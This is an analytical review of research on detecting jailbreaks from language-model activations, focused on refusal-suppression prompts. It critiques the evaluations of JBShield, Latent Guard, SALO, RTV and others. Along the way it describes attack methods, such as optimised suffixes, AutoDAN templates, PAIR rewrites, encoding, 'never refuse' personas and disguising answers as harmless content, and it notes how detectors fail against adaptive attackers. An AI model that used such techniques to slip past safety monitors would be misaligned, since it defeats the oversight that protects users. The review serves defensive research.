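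None of these sets tests refusal-suppression rules, which could raise or lower the score. A ban on apologies might make "sorry" less likely without affecting "illegal", so the words about harm could keep the total high. But a prompt that mentions apologies and warnings might also raise those words' scores in the model's vocabulary, even if the request is harmless. The detector would then flag people who only want a direct answer.

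### Two concepts that must both be active

In the two-score example, a low refusal score helps identify the attack. The detector in *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for a positive sign of the attack. It flags a prompt only if the prompt activates both a "toxic concept" and a "jailbreak concept". Each concept is a direction in the activations of the prompt's last token.

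Calibration requires 30 harmless prompts, 30 harmful prompts and 30 examples of the jailbreak to be detected. The method pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones at random, subtracts one activation from the other, and stacks the differences as the rows of a matrix. A singular value decomposition then finds the direction that accounts for more of the matrix than any other, which is called the toxic concept, vₜ. The same procedure, with the activations of harmful prompts subtracted from those of jailbreak prompts, gives the jailbreak concept, vⱼ. Each concept is computed at the layer where the activations of its two groups of prompts have the lowest average cosine similarity.

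The detector gives a new prompt with activation x two scores:

toxic score = cos(x − mean harmless, vₜ)

jailbreak score = cos(x − mean harmful, vⱼ)

The method as printed also applies a singular value decomposition to these differences, but each difference is a single row, so the decomposition does little more than scale it to length one. Each score has its own threshold, chosen on the calibration prompts to give the largest gap between the share of positive examples above it and the share of negative examples above it.

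The detector needs both conditions because a harmless prompt might activate the jailbreak concept without activating the toxic one. The jailbreak score measures movement away from typical harmful prompts, and harmless prompts are also some distance from typical harmful ones. The toxic condition should rule out these harmless prompts.

Zhang and colleagues tested nine attacks on Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B and 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and calibrated the detector separately for each attack. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy across the five models.

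| Attack | How it changes the request | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-wild prompts | Uses jailbreaks that people shared online | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| GCG | Adds an optimised suffix | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| SAA | Adds a hand-written template and a searched suffix | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| AutoDAN | Evolves a readable template | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| PAIR | Rewrites the request repeatedly | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| DrAttack | Splits the request up and reassembles it | 0.82 | 0.99 |
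| Puzzler | Gives indirect clues to the request | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Zulu | Translates the request | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Base64 | Encodes the request | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The average accuracy was 0.95, compared with 0.62 for Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify unsafe text. No row covers refusal-suppression rules alone. The in-the-wild prompts and SAA may be the closest, because hand-written jailbreaks often forbid refusals and disclaimers, but their scores can't be attributed to that part of the prompt.

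It is also unclear what the reported "accuracy" figures measure. The test sets contained equal numbers of harmless and attack prompts, so a detector that flagged nothing would have an ordinary accuracy of 0.50. Yet several competing detectors have a reported accuracy of 0.00, which makes sense only if the figure is the share of attacks caught. JBShield's own figures don't consistently fit either definition when compared with its F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. On Llama 3 8B, its accuracy of 0.77 against PAIR comes with an F1 of 0.86, but an ordinary accuracy of 0.77 on a balanced set would allow an F1 of no more than about 0.82. In a trial with ten calibration prompts on Mistral 7B, its accuracy of 0.55 comes with an F1 of 0.18, but a detector that caught 55% of the attacks would have an F1 of at least 0.43. The published results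 therefore don't give a dependable false positive rate.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to the control refusal suppression needs. They took 850 AutoDAN prompts and replaced the harmful content with harmless content, leaving the rest of the jailbreak in place. JBShield wrongly flagged 3% of these prompts on Llama 2, 7% on Llama 3 and 9% on Vicuna 7B, but 81% on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B. On those last two models, JBShield usually detected the toxic concept from the jailbreak's wording without any harmful request, though the paper describes the overall result as a slight decline in performance. JBShield's scores of 0.97 and 0.99 against ordinary AutoDAN attacks on the same two models may therefore depend a good deal on recognising the template.

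The toxic concept may also represent something other than harm. When the researchers translated it into words in Mistral 7B, plain harmful requests gave "caution", "warning", "disclaimer" and "ethical". These words could reflect recognition of harm, but they could equally reflect an upcoming caveat in the response. The second reading is plausible because the detector reads the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly refusal. If that reading is right, an attack's rules against disclaimers might lower the toxic score, and JBShield would miss the attack because it requires both of its conditions to be met.

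Zhang and colleagues take the words as evidence that models recognise harm in jailbreak prompts too. This fits the results for optimised suffixes and PAIR, which gave almost the same words as plain harmful requests. It fits less well for Puzzler, which gave mostly unrelated fragments, and SAA, which gave "sure" as well as "sorry".

A refusal-suppression prompt might also come from a type of attack that the detector wasn't calibrated on. When the researchers calibrated JBShield on one attack and tested it on another in Mistral 7B, accuracy was above 0.84 in most cases. Puzzler was the main failure, with an F1 below 0.2. They also collected 100 in-the-wild prompts that had worked on all five models, calibrated on 30 and tested on the other 70. Accuracy ranged from 0.79 to 0.88. These results suggest that the jailbreak concept is partly shared between attacks, as Ball and colleagues found for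 jailbreak vectors. But Derya and Sunar (2026) point out in *Revisiting JBShield* that the main design uses a separate jailbreak direction and layer for each family of attack, which implies that the defender knows the family in advance. They also show that detection weakens considerably when an attacker designs suffixes to evade it.

JBShield can also change the model's reply. When it flags a prompt, it adds the toxic concept to the activations and subtracts the jailbreak concept, each scaled to the typical difference between the calibration groups. This cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%. With only one of the two changes, the rate was 12% or 13%. These results show that both concepts affect whether the model answers, but they don't show whether the toxic concept represents harm or readiness to refuse.

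### Reading harmfulness at the end of the instruction

Latent Guard, a detector built by Zhao and colleagues, flags a prompt if the activations at the last instruction token are closer to the average for harmful requests than to the average for harmless ones. It does not use refusal as a signal. Each average comes from 100 requests. Including some harmful requests that the model had answered improved the results, perhaps because it made the harmful average depend less on refusal. The detector needs no second model and can flag a prompt before the reply begins.

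Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters and reads only the text. The table gives the percentage of prompts each detector classified correctly, with Latent Guard first.

| Prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes | 100 / 100 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100 / 97.8 |
| Persuasive rewrites | 41.6 / 0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
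| Jailbreak templates | 100 / 76.0 | 100 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Harmful requests answered without an attack | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |
| Harmless requests that the model refused | 100 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |

The attack prompts in each column had all succeeded against that column's model, so Latent Guard often detected harm in requests that the model went on to answer. Its clearest advantage was on persuasive rewrites, where Llama Guard 3 caught few or none. Latent Guard still missed between 25% and 58% of these rewrites, as the example with two lowered scores predicts for an attack that makes the request itself look harmless.

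The last row is a hard test of false alarms because these XSTest questions had all already misled the model. But the comparison favours Latent Guard because its harmless average included other XSTest questions.

Latent Guard did much worse on data from other sources. On ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations between users and a chatbot, Llama Guard 3 correctly classified 47% of unsafe prompts and 93% of safe ones. Latent Guard correctly classified 34% of unsafe prompts and 80% of safe ones with Qwen2, and 32% and 84% with Llama 3. With Llama 2, it correctly classified 73% of unsafe prompts but only 35% of safe ones.

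In a second outside test, on OpenAI's moderation dataset, Latent Guard's detection rate depended heavily on which examples went into its stored averages. With Llama 3, it caught 42% of hateful texts and 27% of sexual ones. These figures rose to 91% and 93% after Zhao and colleagues added a small number of examples from the tested category to the harmful average, such as 50 sexual texts. The results cover only harmful categories, so they don't measure false alarms, which could increase as the harmful average moves closer to new material.

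For refusal suppression, the token's position may matter as much as the averages. If the attacker repeats the rules after the request, Latent Guard reads the end of a rule about wording, where the harm in the request may be harder to detect. Reading the last token of the request would avoid this problem, but the software would have to find where the request ends, and a prompt that mixes the request with the rules may have no clear boundary.

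## Detectors that read many layers and token positions

Unlike Latent Guard, a detector that examines every token doesn't need to find where the request ends. Reading several layers can also help, because an attack may weaken a signal at one layer but leave it intact at another.

### Where in a prompt refusal forms

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, looked for the tokens and layers that lead a model to refuse. They used causal tracing, which copies activations from one run of a model into another:

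1. The researchers write two prompts that differ in one word, such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?".
2. They run the model on the harmful prompt and store its activations.
3. They run it on the harmless prompt, but replace one token's activations in three consecutive layers with the stored ones.
4. They check whether the model now refuses the harmless prompt.

They repeated the replacement for every token and layer, first on one pair of prompts in Qwen 2.5 3B and then on 40 pairs.

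Replacing the activations of tokens before the changed word had no effect, because they are the same in both runs. Replacing those of the changed word itself caused refusals even in early layers, since this nearly amounts to putting "bomb" back into the prompt. The next token, the question mark, appears in both prompts, so copying its activations in early layers did almost nothing, but copying them in the middle layers often made the model refuse. The effect weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last one. The further a token was from the harmful word, the deeper the layers at which copying its activations worked.

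A second experiment used 160 pairs in Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. In Llama, copying the token after the harmful word caused a refusal in more than 60% of pairs at the best layers, compared with about 30% for the last token. When the researchers copied six tokens at once, the last six did slightly better, but the prompts were short, so those six often included the token after the harmful word.

Hu and colleagues call this pattern the "refusal trajectory" and conclude that the last token carries a weakened refusal signal. The size of the effect doesn't quite prove this. Copying an earlier token might have more effect even if its signal were no stronger, because an earlier token can also affect the reply through the prompt tokens that follow it, and no prompt tokens follow the last one.

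The copied signal may also represent harm rather than refusal. In the bomb example, the question mark is the last instruction token, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations mainly encode harmfulness. A detector could use either signal, but the tracing covered only plain harmful requests, so it doesn't show that the copied signal remains when a jailbreak is used.

### How SALO scans a prompt

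Hu and colleagues built a detector called SALO (Sparse Activation Localization Operator) to look for this pattern anywhere in a prompt. It reads activations from 11 middle layers (10 to 20 in Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, 5 to 15 in Llama 3.1 8B) and arranges them in a grid with one row per layer and one column per token. Each cell holds the whole activation, not just its refusal score.

SALO slides small filters over this grid, a technique common in image recognition. Each filter covers three layers and two, three or five tokens. At every place in the grid, the filter multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds up the results and sets negative totals to zero. If zₖ(l, t) is the output of filter k at layer l and token t, SALO keeps only the highest output:

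vₖ = max of zₖ(l, t) over all layers and tokens

This step is called max pooling. A linear classifier then weights the highest output from each filter and combines these values into one probability, as a linear probe does with the numbers in an activation.

Suppose a filter's output is 10 at one place and 0 at 99 others. The maximum is 10 and the average is 0.1. If the same request appears in a prompt ten times as long, the average falls to 0.01 but the maximum is still 10. Max pooling can therefore detect a short harmful passage in a long prompt. But a long harmless prompt also gives each filter more chances to produce a high output by accident.

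The researchers trained SALO on about 5,500 prompts from two public datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and ToxicChat. They removed known jailbreaks and prompts longer than 400 tokens, so SALO learned mainly from ordinary harmful and harmless prompts and had to generalise to attacks.

### How many attacks SALO caught

The researchers set each threshold so that the detector flagged 10% of the harmless questions in XSTest, then kept that threshold for all the attacks. The table shows the percentage of prompts that SALO and a linear probe each flagged.

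| Model | Detector | Plain harmful requests | Prefilled replies | Adversarial suffixes | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | SALO | 99.0 | 99.4 | 88.3 | 98.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Linear probe | 99.0 | 96.5 | 82.9 | 99.2 |
| Mistral 7B | SALO | 99.0 | 99.4 | 96.5 | 98.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Linear probe | 98.7 | 68.1 | 71.0 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SALO | 98.3 | 98.8 | 85.4 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Linear probe | 93.4 | 87.3 | 64.2 | 98.8 |

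On adversarial suffixes, SALO beat the probe by about 5 points on Qwen, 21 on Llama and 26 on Mistral. The paper's text gives a margin of up to 75% on Mistral, but its table doesn't support that figure. On XSTest, which tests the separation of harmful from harmless questions and contains no attacks, the probe had a higher AUROC than SALO on Mistral (0.970 against 0.932) and almost the same on Llama. SALO's advantage is therefore in detecting attacks.

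Many of the suffixes failed as attacks. With no detector in place, Llama refused 88.3% of the requests with suffixes, Qwen 71.2% and Mistral 44.6%. On Llama, the attack succeeded on 11.7% of requests and SALO missed 14.6%, so SALO could have missed every successful attack. By the same arithmetic, it must have caught at least 59% of the successful attacks on Qwen and 94% of those on Mistral. The Mistral result is therefore the strongest evidence that SALO detects successful attacks.

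Hu and colleagues also tested a simpler detector that projects the last token's activation onto a difference in means. It caught 0.4% of the suffix attacks on Llama and none on Qwen, but it also caught only 13% of plain harmful requests on Llama and 50% on Qwen. Its AUROC on XSTest was above 0.90 for both models, so the threshold set on XSTest must have transferred poorly to other prompts. The fall from 50% to zero on Qwen suggests that the suffixes weakened the signal at the end of the prompt, but the Llama result is weaker evidence of this because the detector missed most harmful requests even without an attack.

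A version that averaged the activations of all tokens flagged every attacked prompt on both models. But it caught only 32% of plain harmful requests on Llama and 26% on Qwen, and its AUROC on XSTest was slightly below chance. It was probably responding to something else about the attacked prompts, such as the added text.

### Which parts of SALO matter

The researchers changed one part of SALO at a time on Llama 3.1 8B. One version had filters that covered a single token at a single layer, and another averaged each filter's outputs instead of taking the maximum.

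| Version | AUROC on XSTest | Plain harmful requests | Prefilled replies | Adversarial suffixes | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SALO | 0.948 | 98.3% | 98.8% | 85.4% | 100.0% |
| Single-cell filters | 0.953 | 99.0% | 99.2% | 80.0% | 98.0% |
| Average instead of maximum | 0.902 | 92.7% | 96.4% | 75.4% | 0.0% |

With averaging, SALO missed every AutoDAN prompt, even after the researchers reset the threshold. The average probably diluted the signal from the request with the outputs for AutoDAN's template.

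The single-cell filters did almost as well as the full version, although they can't detect patterns that span several tokens or layers. Most of SALO's success therefore seems to come from searching every position for a strong signal. The larger filters, which the researchers designed to capture the refusal trajectory, improved detection of suffixes by about five points and made little difference elsewhere.

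SALO also doesn't depend on an exact choice of layers. When the researchers moved or resized the layer window, detection of suffixes stayed between 85% and 89% on Qwen and between 79% and 87% on Llama. But narrowing Qwen's window to six layers reduced the AUROC on XSTest from 0.946 to 0.860.

### What token order protects

Hu and colleagues argue that an attacker can't use a suffix to erase the signal SALO looks for, even if the suffix stops the refusal at the end of the prompt. The suffix comes after the request, so it can't change the activations of the request's tokens.

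Max pooling makes this protection stronger. Adding text after the request gives the filters more places to respond, but it can't lower their highest output within the request. A suffix can still lower the final harmfulness score if it strongly activates a filter that has a negative weight in the classifier. It also changes the output of any filter that covers both the end of the request and the token after it. These effects may be why SALO caught fewer suffix attacks than plain harmful requests on all three models.

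Token order does not protect against text that comes before the request, such as the first copy of the rules in Wei and colleagues' refusal-suppression prompt. When the model processes the harmful word, it can already attend to a rule against negative remarks about the subject. If that rule makes the model represent the request as less harmful, SALO's filters may respond less strongly.

This is only a deduction from the order of the tokens, because Hu and colleagues did not test refusal-suppression prompts. The first copy of the rules might change the request's activations in ways that don't affect SALO's results.

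SALO caught at least 98.8% of AutoDAN prompts, which is somewhat reassuring because AutoDAN's templates usually put some of their text before the request. But SALO may have reacted to the template itself, as JBShield often did on two models, and the SALO study didn't include harmless requests in the same template.

Researchers could measure the effect by putting the rules only before the request and checking whether SALO's filters respond less strongly to the request's tokens than they do without the rules.

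SALO also depends on the model recognising that a request is harmful. Hu and colleagues warn that a request in Base64 may escape detection if the model doesn't decode it. The attacks in the table were not designed to evade SALO. The researchers separately tested attackers who know the detector.

### RTV and combinations of scores that don't fit

Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), a detector by Derya and Sunar, measures the refusal score at several layers and token positions. It computes the cosine similarity between the activations and the refusal direction at layers 18, 25 and 32 of Llama 3 8B for each of the last five tokens, which gives a profile of 15 numbers.

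SALO aims to flag any harmful prompt. RTV treats a plain harmful request as legitimate, because the model should refuse it on its own. It flags a prompt only if its profile is unusual for both harmless and plain harmful prompts.

RTV measures how unusual a profile is by its Mahalanobis distance from a group of prompts:

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the prompt's profile and μ is the group's average profile. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each number varies within the group and which numbers rise and fall together. If there are only two numbers, with a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

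d² = (a² + b² − 2ρab) / (1 − ρ²)

where a and b are the distances of the two numbers from their averages, in standard deviations.

In an invented example, the two numbers are the refusal scores at layers 18 and 32. Harmless prompts average 0.1 at both layers, and harmful prompts average 0.6. In both groups, each score has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the correlation between the two scores is 0.8.

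| Prompt | Layer 18 | Layer 32 | Distance from harmless | Distance from harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| Attack with uneven scores | 0.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 6.1 |
| Attack with both scores lowered | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 5.3 |

The harmless request and the uneven attack are equally far from the harmless average by ordinary distance. Each of their scores is one standard deviation from its average, so no single score is unusual. But the two scores normally rise and fall together, and in the uneven attack one is above its average while the other is below. RTV takes the smaller of the two distances for each prompt, so a threshold of 3 would flag only the uneven attack. The last attack's scores match those of an average harmless prompt, so RTV can't detect it.

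Derya and Sunar calibrated RTV on 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, with no jailbreaks. A covariance matrix for 15 numbers has 120 distinct entries, which is a lot to estimate from 100 prompts. They therefore used Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard method that makes such estimates more stable. They aimed for a threshold that would flag 5% of the harmless and plain harmful prompts combined.

The paper's formula for the refusal direction should give harmful prompts higher scores than harmless ones, but its plots show the reverse. This doesn't affect detection, because changing the sign of all 15 numbers leaves the distances unchanged.

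RTV performed best on 164 adversarial suffixes that Derya and Sunar had optimised to evade JBShield. It achieved an AUROC of 0.995 and caught all 164 at a false positive rate of 5%, or 81% at a rate of 1%. However, the researchers had designed RTV after studying these attacks' profiles, which were between the harmless and harmful groups at layer 18 and closer to the harmful group at layer 32. The tests on nine other attacks are therefore more informative. The table shows the detection accuracy the researchers report for RTV and JBShield on these attacks, with 50 prompts per attack.

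| Attack | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| In-the-wild prompts | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| GCG (optimised suffix) | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| SAA (template and searched suffix) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AutoDAN | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| PAIR | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| DrAttack | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Puzzler | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Zulu | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Base64 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

JBShield had 30 examples of each attack for calibration, while RTV had none, which gave JBShield an advantage in the comparison. RTV's weakest result was on PAIR, where it caught 29 of 50 prompts (58%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 71%).

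Derya and Sunar attribute RTV's misses on PAIR to profiles that look harmless. However, Chua and colleagues found a high refusal signal in Llama 3.1 8B under successful PAIR attacks, so some of the missed attacks could instead have profiles like those of plain harmful requests, which RTV also accepts.

The perfect results on Zulu and Base64 need a control. RTV's harmless calibration prompts came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, so RTV might flag any prompt in Zulu or Base64, even a harmless one. It might also flag a harmless request with a long list of rules about wording. Derya and Sunar did not test harmless prompts of these kinds.

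The false positive rate on new prompts is also uncertain, because in the experiment on calibration size the researchers set the thresholds on the test prompts themselves. This is why the rates for harmless and harmful test prompts average exactly 5% every time, for instance 7% and 3% with the full calibration set. With those thresholds, 20 calibration prompts per group were enough for RTV to catch all 164 suffixes, but with 10 per group it caught only 79%.

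Reading more layers and tokens helped modestly on these suffixes. RTV caught 160 of the 164 when it read five tokens at layer 18 alone, and all 164 when it also read the other two layers. With all three layers but only the last token, it caught 152.

Token order doesn't protect RTV, because it reads the last five tokens of the prompt, and text before or after the request can affect their activations. Llama 3's template puts five fixed tokens between the user's text and the reply, so RTV may be reading only template tokens. It relies on attacks lowering the refusal scores unevenly. If refusal-suppression rules lowered all 15 scores to the harmless range, RTV would miss the attack. Derya and Sunar did not test such rules alone, and the result on in-the-wild prompts doesn't replace that test, as was also true for JBShield.

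### Other ways to follow a prompt through a model

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, track which known prompts a new prompt resembles at each layer. Their detector, MTK, records the ranks of the nearest harmless prompts in a stored collection. An outlier detector trained only on harmless prompts then flags unusual sequences of ranks. The idea is that a jailbreak starts close to harmful requests and moves towards harmless ones in later layers.

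The suffixes that Derya and Sunar studied moved the other way along the refusal direction, towards the harmful group in the last layer. Both descriptions could be right, because the studies used different measures and attacks. But the contrast makes it unlikely that all jailbreaks follow the same path through the layers.

Across ten attacks on Llama 2 7B, MTK had a mean AUROC of 0.94. With a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, it caught 95% of jailbreaks and flagged 2% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words. The MTK paper cites refusal suppression as an example of an attack that exploits competing objectives, but these averages don't show how well MTK detects it.

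A model's uncertainty about the next word may also change over the course of a prompt. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, converted each token's activation into probabilities for the next token and computed their entropy, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. They then measured whether entropy tends to rise or fall along the prompt, using Kendall's τ:

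τ = (pairs of positions where entropy rises − pairs where it falls) / all pairs

For the entropies 5, 4, 4.5 and 3, entropy rises in one pair and falls in five, so τ is about −0.67. Harmful prompts tended to have falling entropy in Llama and Qwen and rising entropy in Gemma. This trend separated harmful from harmless prompts better than average entropy did, and it was clearest in the intermediate layers.

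Nikolenko and colleagues call the harmful prompts jailbreaks, but they took the prompts from collections of harmful requests and did not check whether any got a model to comply. The results therefore provide little evidence about how an attack affects the signal. A list of wording rules would add many tokens whose entropies could hide or reverse the trend. The researchers describe the method as a diagnostic, not a finished detector.

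### Differences that don't depend on refusal

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, looked for patterns across whole prompts. For each layer, they stacked the activations of many prompts into a three-dimensional table, or tensor, indexed by prompt n, token position t and activation entry j. They then approximated it as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

X[n, t, j] ≈ a₁[n] b₁[t] c₁[j] + … + a₂₀[n] b₂₀[t] c₂₀[j]

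In each term, b describes where in the prompt the pattern occurs, c describes which entries of the activation it involves, and a measures how strongly each prompt shows it. This reduces a prompt to 20 numbers per layer. A small classifier uses these numbers to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts. The researchers also applied the method to the outputs of the attention step alone.

They tested eight models, including base models without safety training, instruction-tuned models, and a Llama 3.1 8B with its refusal behaviour removed. One of the eight, Mamba, isn't a transformer. The attacks were readable prompts of the kind people share online, such as personas, role play and explicit instructions to ignore safety. Such instructions may be refusal suppression in the broad sense used by Giarrusso and colleagues, but the study doesn't report them separately. It included no optimised suffixes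 or PAIR prompts.

Kadali and Papalexakis report consistently high F1 scores, which they plot for each layer without giving exact values. The classifier worked from early layers onwards, even in base models. Base models haven't had safety training to refuse harmful requests, so the classifier probably wasn't relying on a suppressed refusal signal. Jailbreaks of this kind often differ from ordinary prompts in length, style and subject, and any of these could explain the result. Ruling this out would require harmless prompts with the same personas and instructions as the jailbreaks.

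The researchers also tried to stop attacks by skipping the layers where the classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7. They ran this test on the Llama model without refusal behaviour, using 100 jailbreaks and 100 harmless prompts:

| What the researchers skipped | Jailbreaks without a harmful answer | Harmless prompts answered normally |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 78 | 94 |
| Attention only | 61 | 92 |

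These figures describe the replies after the intervention, not the detection rate, and incoherent or cut-off replies to jailbreaks count as successes. The paper doesn't report how many of the 100 jailbreaks would have worked if the model had used all its layers, so it's unclear how many attacks the method stopped.

Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked when the model skipped whole layers were persona or role-play prompts, some with phrases such as "never refuse". Kadali and Papalexakis suggest that these prompts repeat their instructions so often that some of the instructions' influence survives. Repeating rules might help refusal-suppression prompts in the same way.

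## False alarms, text filters and attackers who adapt

A nurse asking about a drug interaction may tell the model not to suggest consulting a professional, and a programmer may ask for code without caveats. A detector that reacts to such wording rules would flag these users as well as attackers. Comparing refusal-suppression attacks with plain harmless questions can't reveal this problem, because only the attacks contain the rules.

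### A test with four groups of prompts

These detectors need to be tested on harmful and harmless requests, each with and without the refusal-suppression rules. Which of the four groups a detector should flag depends on its purpose. RTV is meant to detect attacks, so it should flag only harmful requests with the rules. SALO and Latent Guard are meant to detect harmful requests, so they should flag those with or without the rules. None of them should flag a harmless request just because the user wants a direct answer.

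| What the detector flags | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Every prompt with the rules | It responds to the rules |
| Harmful requests, but only without the rules | It relies on a signal that the attack suppresses |
| Harmful requests in both forms, and harmless ones with the rules | It responds to harm and also to the rules |
| Harmful requests in both forms | It responds to harm, which is an error only if its purpose is to single out attacks |

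Suppose a detector's average score is 0.1 for harmless requests and 0.3 for harmful ones, and the rules add 0.5 to both. Attacks then score 0.8. If researchers test only attacks and prompts without rules, a threshold of 0.5 looks perfect. But harmless requests with the rules score 0.6, so the same threshold flags them all. The four averages expose the error:

interaction = (harmful with rules − harmful without) − (harmless with rules − harmless without)

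Here the interaction is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the rules have the same effect whether or not the request is harmful. A detector that recognises the attack should show a larger effect on harmful requests.

The wording of the rules should also differ between the detector's training data and the test, or the detector could pass by memorising one list of rules. Researchers would need to report results separately for harmful requests that the model answered and those it refused, since a failed attack may leave the refusal signal intact.

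Several tests of activation detectors cover part of this design. Kadali and Papalexakis used only jailbreaks and harmless prompts. Their test jailbreaks came from the same collection as the training jailbreaks, so the two sets probably share a style. The tests of RTV covered three groups but omitted harmless requests with attack text. The tests of JBShield included such requests, placed in AutoDAN templates, and the false positive rate varied widely between models.

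*Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests detectors on twelve families of jailbreak and several kinds of harmless prompt, including real conversations and the deliberately difficult OR-Bench. It also corrects a flaw in the published data for SAA, the attack that combines a template with a searched suffix. The published prompts all made essentially the same request and differed mainly in their suffixes, so a detector could score well by recognising that request. The study built 850 new prompts with different requests and also tested those requests without the suffixes. This isolates the suffix's effect on harmful requests, but doing the same for harmless requests would require adding the suffixes to them too. The study reused the old suffixes without adapting them to the new requests, so some may no longer work as attacks.

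Researchers also have to decide how to label a harmless request inside a jailbreak. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) counts some of these prompts as jailbreaks, so a detector that lets them through is scored as missing an attack. But a user who only wants a direct answer would see flagging the same kind of prompt as a false alarm. Two studies could therefore score the same detector behaviour in opposite ways.

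### False alarms when attacks are rare

If attacks are a small share of all prompts, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose 100 of 100,000 prompts are attacks, and a detector catches 88% of them but flags 10% of legitimate prompts. The two percentages are roughly SALO's rates for adversarial suffixes on Qwen 2.5 7B, with false positives measured on XSTest. The detector would flag 88 attacks and 9,990 legitimate prompts, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

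If p is the share of prompts that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are correct = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

| False positive rate | Attacks flagged | Legitimate prompts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88 | 9,990 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 88 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 88 | about 100 | 47% |

The table holds detection at 88%, but a stricter threshold usually misses more attacks, as RTV's did at a false positive rate of 1%.

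SALO would probably flag far fewer than 10% of ordinary prompts, because XSTest is deliberately hard. One of its harmless questions, which Zhang and colleagues quote in their paper on the MTK detector, is about Harry Potter's criminal history. Hu and colleagues expect SALO's false positive rate to be negligible on less ambiguous traffic, but they did not measure it. They acknowledge that testing one threshold on XSTest does not replace testing on a particular deployment's traffic.

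Small test sets can't confirm very low false-alarm rates. XSTest has 250 harmless questions, so a single false alarm gives a rate of 0.4%. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

### High AUROC with many false flags

Xu, in *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.960 that nevertheless made more false flags than correct ones. Xu added learned suffixes to 800 harmful requests and sent them to Llama 3.2 1B. The model gave clearly harmful replies to 47 and clearly refused 752. For each reply, the detector averages the activations of the first eight tokens at layer 9 and compares the result with labelled examples from training:

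score = mean distance to the 5 nearest refusals − mean distance to the 5 nearest harmful replies

The test set contained 14 harmful replies and 226 refusals. AUROC compares one harmful reply with one refusal at a time, so the number in each group doesn't affect its expected value. Xu also reports an AUPRC of 0.587, which is the area under a curve that plots the share of flags that are correct against the share of harmful replies caught. AUPRC falls when many refusals rank above the harmful replies. Random scores would give an AUPRC of about 0.06, because only 14 of the 240 replies were harmful.

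At the threshold Xu used, the reported accuracy of 0.883 and F1 of 0.481 imply that the detector caught 13 harmful replies, missed one and flagged 27 refusals. Those 27 false alarms were 12% of the refusals but two-thirds of the flags. With equal numbers of harmful replies and refusals, the same error rates would have made 89% of flags correct.

Xu attributes the low AUPRC to how scattered the harmful replies were. On average, these replies were about as far from the nearest training refusals (2.91) as from the nearest harmful replies (2.98). The scatter may have contributed, but the imbalance between the groups explains much of the gap. The 27 false flags were refusals of attempted attacks, so they don't show how often the detector would flag ordinary users.

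The detector reads the opening of the reply, where refusals tend to use stock phrases. Refusal-suppression rules would make those phrases rarer, and could make refusals harder to distinguish from harmful answers.

### What a text classifier can still detect

Refusal-suppression rules can remove apologies and warnings from a reply, but the reply is useful to the attacker only if it contains the harmful information. A classifier that judges content can therefore still catch an answer that counting refusal phrases would miss. The rules also discourage words like "illegal" and "dangerous", so a crude filter might lose some of its cues, but a reply explaining how to forge a prescription would still contain the instructions.

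*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a text-filtering system from Anthropic. The researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, used it to generate training examples, and trained two classifiers on them, one to read the user's prompt and one to read the reply as the model writes it.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around these classifiers. An attacker can scatter a request through a long prompt and have the model reassemble it, or tell the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals food flavourings. Anthropic therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. Testers found two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts against it, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older pair of classifiers. With so few vulnerabilities, a difference at least this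 large in the new classifier's favour would occur by chance about one time in four if the two systems were equally robust.

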